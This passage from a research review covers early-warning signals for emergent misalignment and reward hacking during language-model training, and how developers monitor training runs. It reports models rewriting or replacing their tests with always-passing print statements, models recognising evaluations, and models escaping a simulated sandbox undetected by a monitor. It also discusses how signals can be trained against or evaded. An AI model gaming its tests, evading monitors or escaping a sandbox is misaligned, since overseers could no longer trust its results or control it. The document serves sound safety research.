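| Qwen3-30B-Base | Step 32 | 100% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before they became detectably misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore recommend stopping training early. But they graded 720 responses at a time, too few to reliably detect a small increase in harmful answers, so the misalignment may have started earlier than the table shows.

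Learning the skill is also a weak warning. Like memorisation before grokking, it would probably happen even in models that never make the later jump, including the seven here that never became misaligned. It is also a poor guide to timing, since Qwen3-235B's last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

Other behaviour may change before a model loses alignment. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Arnold and Lörch (2025), who divided the overall change in a model's answers into parts. Loss of alignment made up only about 3% of the total and came last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. An evaluation that tested only for harmful answers would have missed most of the change.

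### Does an internal change come first?

Much of the internal evidence comes from models fine-tuned with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them, called adapters. The smallest kind of adapter adds a multiple of a single direction to the model's internal vectors, so researchers can follow almost everything that fine-tuning changes by tracking how this direction changes during training.

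*Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes two findings that suggest an internal change happens early. Turner and colleagues (2025) found that the adapters they studied learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow range of training steps. Arnold and Lörch found that the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient, peaked well before the behaviour changed, and proposed using the peak as an early-warning signal.

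Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not reproduce this pattern reliably. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again, saving the adapter every five steps. To detect a turn, they compared the movement of the adapter's vector v on either side of each step t:

rotation signal = cosine of the angle between v(t + 5) − v(t) and v(t − 5) − v(t)

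The cosine is −1 if v moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and 1 if it reverses direction. Because the formula uses the adapter from five steps later, an alarm computed during training would be at least five steps late.

The rotation signal spiked at about step 200 in the first phase of training, but this did not match the rise in harmful answers. In the later phases it had no similar spike and rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less harmful. The gradient norm also had a brief spike at about step 200, which Rao and colleagues consider spurious.

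Their experiment suggests a likely source of false alarms. The gradient norm jumped each time they switched datasets, including the switch from risky advice to sound advice. A peak may therefore reflect only a change in training data. To use a peak as a warning of misalignment, researchers would need to compare it with the peak during harmless fine-tuning on equally unfamiliar data.

Rao and colleagues' failure to reproduce the pattern is not decisive, because they used only one base model. They also tested its answers far less often than they saved its adapters, so they could date the internal changes more precisely than the change in behaviour. In addition, they measured the rotation spike in a run with a single small adapter, but compared it with harmful answers from runs with larger adapters throughout the model. It is still unclear whether the internal change regularly comes before the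 behavioural one. The loss-covariance method reportedly gave early warning of emergent misalignment too, but its developers did not report a false-alarm rate.

### A persona that becomes active before the answers change

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found an internal signal that was more sensitive than their test of behaviour, but they varied the training data and did not follow the signal through training. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for directions that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder breaks down a model's internal vectors into combinations of a few directions, chosen from a very long list. One of the directions they found, which they call the "toxic persona", was normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

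Adding this direction to GPT-4o's internal vectors made the model give harmful answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models made them less harmful. This is good evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour. In the main comparison, its activity also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones, though the researchers had used some of the same models to find the direction.

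They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the direction was already noticeably more active, but the misalignment score was still zero. Harmful answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and at 75% for code.

Whether this is an early warning depends on what it is supposed to predict. The copies trained on 5% bad examples finished training without measurable misalignment, so an alarm in those runs would be false as a prediction of their own behaviour. The same alarm would be useful to a developer who planned to train another model on more of the same data. Testing lead time would require measuring the direction and the harmful answers repeatedly during a single run.

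A monitor also has to track how active such a direction is, because its existence alone is not a warning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions for personas form early in pretraining and still affect a model's behaviour after all later training. Another approach is to predict the outcome before fine-tuning begins. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal response to each test question at that stage could predict how aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. This may help identify vulnerable topics, but it does not predict when the change will happen.

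According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Fierro and Roger (2025) tested a signal that can be used during training. They compared each change in the weights with a direction known to produce misalignment, and could detect it without asking the model any questions. The evidence so far covers models with up to 7 billion parameters. Detecting a change is also easier than predicting it.

### Reward hacking during reinforcement learning

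In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own answers and training makes highly scored answers more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave programming problems to two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters. The models had access to the code that tested their solutions, but nobody told them to change it.

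From the first training step, the models tried to rewrite the tests, but they usually failed because their solutions could not pass the new versions. Between about steps 10 and 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems properly. They then returned to cheating, this time by replacing the tests with print commands that always passed. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

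Wu and Tang looked for an internal direction that represents taking shortcuts. They used 60 pairs of sentences about everyday subjects, and the sentences in each pair were alike except that one described a shortcut. They calculated the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two sentences in each pair and averaged these differences to get the direction. They then measured how far the vectors for each programming answer pointed in this direction.

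The average shortcut score rose at the same time as the rate of cheating, and it stayed flat in control runs where the models had no access to the tests. This makes it a promising detector of cheating, especially since Wu and Tang found the direction without any examples of cheating at programming. But they report no lead time, and the early attempts to rewrite the tests were already visible in the models' answers.

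A stricter control would be a model that could cheat but doesn't. The 4-billion-parameter model didn't cheat when Wu and Tang gave it easier problems, because it could earn enough reward honestly. When they limited how many correct answers could count towards each update, the model returned to cheating sooner. How much reward a model can earn honestly may therefore help predict reward hacking without any internal measurement.

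General measures of geometry are likely to raise false alarms here. Li, Agrawal and colleagues found that effective rank fell steadily in a model with 8 billion parameters during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A fall could therefore be normal for this kind of training, whether or not the model has started to cheat.

Other internal methods detect reward hacking within individual answers. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appear inside a model before they appear in its final answer. This warning comes while the model is generating the answer, not thousands of training steps ahead. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) uses gradients to find reward hacking that a model's written reasoning does not reveal.

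### A forecast based on behaviour

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) predicted the onset of reward hacking before the training run began. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of a model's sampled answers were hacks. The starting rate of hacking was not enough to predict onset, because some models that hacked more often at first took longer to reach it.

Their simulator ignores the network's weights. For each programming problem, it stores the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and any other answer. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers at random and updates the probabilities according to

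new probabilities ∝ α × old probabilities + β

where α and β depend on the answers drawn. Suppose that the probabilities are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70, that α is 1.2, 1.5 and 0.9 for the three types, and that β is zero. After rescaling to add up to 1, the new probabilities are about 0.24, 0.15 and 0.62. Hacking has grown fastest, which makes hacks more likely in the next batch. The full version applies the same kind of update to a transformed version of the probabilities.

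Deng and colleagues learned the rules for α and β from ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then simulated eight new training recipes for a model with 4 billion parameters and compared the results with ten real runs of each. The simulator's predictions of the median onset had a typical error of 11.3%. Predictions based on five real runs of a recipe had an error of 23.5% when tested on the other five, partly because onset varies widely from run to run. The simulated and real rankings of the recipes by how soon hacking would take over had a correlation of 0.85.

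Deng and colleagues used the simulator's forecasts to search for better orders in which to present the same problems. They found orders that let training continue almost twice as long before hacking took over. Presenting the problems from easy to hard made hacking worse.

This test is more demanding than those most internal signals have faced, because it covers new recipes and a larger model. But the simulator requires earlier runs on the same pool of problems and a detector that can already recognise the hack, so it could not forecast a kind of cheating that the detector misses or that never appeared in those runs.

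## Use in safety monitoring during training

A developer using these signals has to decide what to measure, what counts as an alarm and how to respond to one. The published signals may be good enough to help choose which checkpoints to examine, but they are too unreliable to justify stopping a run automatically or to show that a run is safe.

### From probe set to response

Before the run starts, developers choose a probe set. A random sample of training text may reveal changes that nobody anticipated, but developers need to add examples for specific risks, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or programming tasks with a flaw in the scoring. At regular intervals, a program runs the current model on the probe set, calculates the signal and compares it with a baseline. The baseline usually has to come from the same run, and developers have to reset it when they change the data or the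 learning rate.

The log-probability residual of Wang and colleagues is a small working example of such an alarm. They ran all their experiments on one laptop graphics card, so the calculation is practical for small models. They intend the alarm to mark periods for closer inspection, not to serve as a rule for intervening.

Saving a checkpoint is the least expensive response to a warning. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Restarting training from the checkpoint also requires the update rule's running averages, which can take up several times as much space. An extra round of safety tests costs more, and a pause costs much more than that because the computers stand idle. In a 100-day run, ten one-day pauses for false alarms would add 10% to the schedule.

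If an alarm precedes the behaviour it predicts, extra tests run on the same day will probably find nothing, and developers may dismiss a correct alarm as false. They therefore need to test again after the signal's usual lead time.

### When developers test

The first safety frameworks of three large developers scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, which counts improvements in algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic's policy of September 2023 required tests for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase, including partway through a training run. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for tests after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's of May 2024 aimed to test after every sixfold increase. All three companies have since revised these documents.

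Testing a model each time the amount of training has grown by a fixed factor leaves long gaps late in the run. If the factor is four, tests might fall after a sixteenth of the run, after a quarter and at the end, so three quarters of the training would happen between the last two tests. With a factor of two, half of it still would. An internal signal could prompt an extra test during that gap.

OpenAI now runs a fixed set of tests on its models, monitors them during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises a report in The Decoder.

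### Why behavioural tests are weakening

The main argument for internal signals is that a model's answers are becoming less informative. A model that can tell it is probably being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in ordinary use. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

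The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the possibility, whether or not its behaviour changed as a result. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model does. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only problems that would take six minutes.

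AISI also told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards switched off but still refused in 64% of trials, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

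These results confirm a concern raised in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), an AISI report based on 25 expert interviews. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties have weakened faster than they expected. Mills (2026) raises the possibility in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that a model can become safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

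Testing the model before reinforcement learning begins is a poor substitute for monitoring it during training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) found that most of the seven safety benchmarks it examined failed to predict later misalignment. The best predictor was a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's stated opinion. In one training environment, models with safer sycophancy scores tended to become less misaligned (rank correlation −0.87). The correlation was −0.57 in a second environment, and 0.31 and not significant in a third.

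AISI's evidence gives developers a reason to look for other methods, but it doesn't show that internal signals work. Evaluation awareness can also affect some of these signals. The effective dimensionality of a model's representations, unlike the weight norm, depends on the prompt, and a model that recognises a test may process it differently from an ordinary request.

### Traits that spread without being rewarded

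Research on reinforcement learning may help developers decide which behaviours to watch. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training can spread a trait that it never rewards. They give each answer a trait score s, which might be 1 if the answer agrees with a user's hint and 0 if it doesn't. They also define ω as the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the scores stay the same, then

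change in the average trait score = Cov(ω, s)

where Cov is the covariance. This is the selection part of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait changes from one generation to the next. Suppose an update makes correct answers 1.2 times as likely and wrong answers 0.8 times as likely:

| Answer | Probability before | ω | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees with the hint | 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
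| Correct, disagrees | 0.20 | 1.2 | 0.24 |
| Wrong, agrees with the hint | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Wrong, disagrees | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.24 |

The reward depends only on correctness, but agreement with the hint still rises from 50% to 52% in one update because the hint is more often right than wrong in these answers.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on a 0.5-billion-parameter language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the hints were right. After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely matched the measured change.

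The equation can account for a change only after the update, because calculating ω requires the updated model. But developers can check beforehand whether a trait is more common in highly rewarded answers. In a simulation by Soubki and colleagues, traits spread if they went with better answers and declined if they went with worse ones. A trait that appears in none of the answers cannot spread this way, so the check cannot warn of entirely new behaviour.

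Soubki and colleagues recommend monitoring untargeted traits throughout training. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, addresses the same problem with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can remove the cause of a misaligned trait.

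Reward-seeking is a trait of particular concern. A reward-seeking model works out what will earn reward and does that instead of the intended task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, training on a more varied set of tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to take over, even if it is very rare at the start. That would be a reason for developers to monitor more closely when they broaden the mix of tasks.

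Evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took several checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run and fine-tuned each on documents describing the preferences of its grader and of another authority. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preferences more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

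### Obstacles in large training runs

A general signal such as spectral entropy may show that a model is changing, but not whether the change is harmful. Learning to translate Portuguese and learning to deceive a grader could both make the losses on many examples fluctuate together. Researchers know which change to expect in small experiments on modular addition, but in a large run they would have to find out what had changed after each alarm.

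Large models also learn many things at once. Suppose a model acquires 500 skills at random times over 1,000 checkpoints, and each transition takes ten checkpoints. On average, five transitions are under way at any moment, and fewer than 1% of checkpoints have none. A signal that responds to every transition would almost never return to baseline, and one dangerous transition would be hard to pick out.

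Enlarging a random probe set does little to catch rare behaviours, because one relevant example among thousands would hardly move the signal. Choosing examples deliberately solves this problem, but only for behaviours that someone has already thought of.

Developers also have few chances to calibrate a threshold, because they rarely repeat their largest runs. Small experiments suggest that one run can be a poor guide to the next. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a toy project, a 2-billion-parameter model chose its own rewards in 60 training runs. Every run began with the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all 60 models ended up somewhat different. Some claimed to have feelings, while others became political loyalists or produced strings of hyphenated words. Part of this variety may come from how the reward request was worded, which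 differed between two groups of 30 runs.

Developers can use smaller runs of the same recipe to set a warning threshold, but a threshold that works at one size may fail at another. Changes to the recipe also cause problems. Howe found that controlling the weight norm made a previously reliable predictor useless.

Finally, developers can ruin a signal by training against it. If they penalise activity along an internal direction linked to deception, the model may become less deceptive, or it may represent deception in another direction. Both outcomes lower the signal. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give a similar warning in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* about a model's written reasoning, which they consider useful but possibly fragile evidence. They urge developers to consider how their decisions will affect it.

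Even if a team keeps the signal out of the loss, it can still end up selecting training recipes that evade the alarm. Suppose it tries 20 harmful recipes, each with an independent 10% chance of not setting off the alarm, and keeps any that pass. The chance that at least one gets through is about 88%. The team could check the recipe it chooses with a second signal that played no part in the choice.

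### Monitors for specific traits

Targeted monitors avoid some of these difficulties because they measure a named trait. The best-known are persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A language model takes a written description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and writes test questions and instructions that encourage or discourage the trait. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction. The difference between its average internal vectors in the two cases gives a direction for the trait, which is the persona vector.

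Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that how far fine-tuning moved a model along a trait's vector correlated strongly with how much of the trait the model later showed. They compared models before and after fine-tuning, so the result supports using the vectors to detect a trait but does not establish a lead time. OpenAI's "toxic persona" direction and Wu and Tang's shortcut direction work similarly. A rise along either direction is more informative than a general alarm because it suggests what kind of behaviour to test for.

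The direction that represents a trait may change during training. If it rotates by 60 degrees, activity along the old direction falls by half even though the trait is as strong as before. Soubki and colleagues avoided this in their experiment on internal traits by training only the layers after the one they measured, which kept that layer's representations fixed. A developer training the whole network could instead recalculate the direction at each checkpoint, but this takes more computation, and a change in the score could then come from the new direction rather than from the model's behaviour.

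Targeted monitors also produce more false alarms as their number grows. If each of 50 monitors goes off by mistake at 0.1% of checkpoints, and their errors are independent, at least one goes off at about 5% of checkpoints. Targeted monitors still miss any trait that nobody chose to monitor, so a general signal remains useful alongside them.

### A run with 1,000 checkpoints

False alarms can quickly exhaust a testing budget. Suppose a run saves 1,000 checkpoints and a full safety evaluation of each one costs 0.1% as much as the training. Evaluating every checkpoint would double the cost of the run, so the developers set aside 3% of the training cost, which pays for 30 evaluations.

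The team runs ten of its 30 evaluations on a regular schedule, one every 100 checkpoints, and reserves the other 20 for alarms. Each alarm needs two evaluations, one immediately and one after the usual lead time, so the team can follow up ten alarms. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random. One harmful change will occur, and there is an 80% chance that the signal will trigger an alarm beforehand.

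| Other checkpoints that set off the alarm | False alarms | Cost of following up every alarm, including the real one | Chance of following up the real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 1.2% of training | 80% |
| 1% | 10 | 2.2% | 73% |
| 5% | 50 | 10.2% | 16% |
| 10% | 100 | 20.2% | 8% |

At 5%, the alarm is still much better than choosing checkpoints at random, but the team will probably miss the real warning. The scheduled evaluations limit the damage by catching any lasting change within 100 checkpoints, provided that the tests can recognise it. The benefit of the alarm is therefore earlier notice, and developers should compare the resources it needs with those needed to test more often.

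Existing signals may belong near the 5% row. In the test by Wang and colleagues, half the runs that did not grok produced a false alarm. Each run lasted 6,000 steps, enough for twelve separate windows of 500 steps. If the windows were independent, a 50% chance of a false alarm per run would mean about 6% per window. This conversion is rough because neighbouring windows tend to give similar readings, and a window in a small network is not the same as a checkpoint in a large one.

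An alarm should not pause training by itself, also because of the number of checks. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per checkpoint, the lowest in the table, there is a 99% chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 independent checks, so an automatic pause would interrupt almost every harmless run.

A short screening test can make the 5% row manageable. The team might measure the probability of harmful answers to a few hundred questions, using a twentieth of the compute of a full evaluation. Screening all 51 alarms twice would use about 0.5% of training compute. If the screen dismissed nine in ten false alarms, six alarms would remain, including the real one. Following them up would use another 1.2%, bringing the total to about 1.7%, within the 2% available for alarms. But if the screen missed a fifth of real warnings, the chance of catching the harmful change would fall from 80% to 64%.

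### Choosing checkpoints and certifying safety

Developers can reasonably use these signals now to choose which checkpoints to examine, because a false alarm wastes an evaluation and scheduled tests can still catch a missed change. Alarms can also help them decide which checkpoints to put through compute-intensive tests, such as the reward-seeking test, which requires fine-tuning copies of every checkpoint it examines. For this purpose, a signal only has to point to useful checkpoints more often than a regular schedule would. Developers can test that by recording what alarm-triggered and scheduled evaluations find.

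Saved checkpoints also help developers investigate a problem after it has occurred. If the final model has a harmful behaviour that persisted once it appeared, developers can find when it started by testing the middle checkpoint, discarding the half of the run that cannot contain the start, and repeating. About ten evaluations are enough to locate the start among 1,000 checkpoints. Developers can then look for an internal change just before that point and monitor it as a candidate signal in the next run, which would be the first fair test of whether it predicts the behaviour.

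The absence of an alarm does not justify certifying that no harmful change is coming. Suppose 5% of runs contain one. Across both sets of seeds in the test by Wang and colleagues, the alarm gave warning of 40% of jumps and went off in 26% of runs without one. If it performed equally well here, a run with no alarm would still have a 4.1% chance of containing a harmful change. Even a signal that caught 80% of the changes, with the same false-alarm rate, would leave a 1.4% chance. That figure would apply only to the kinds of change developers had tested it on.
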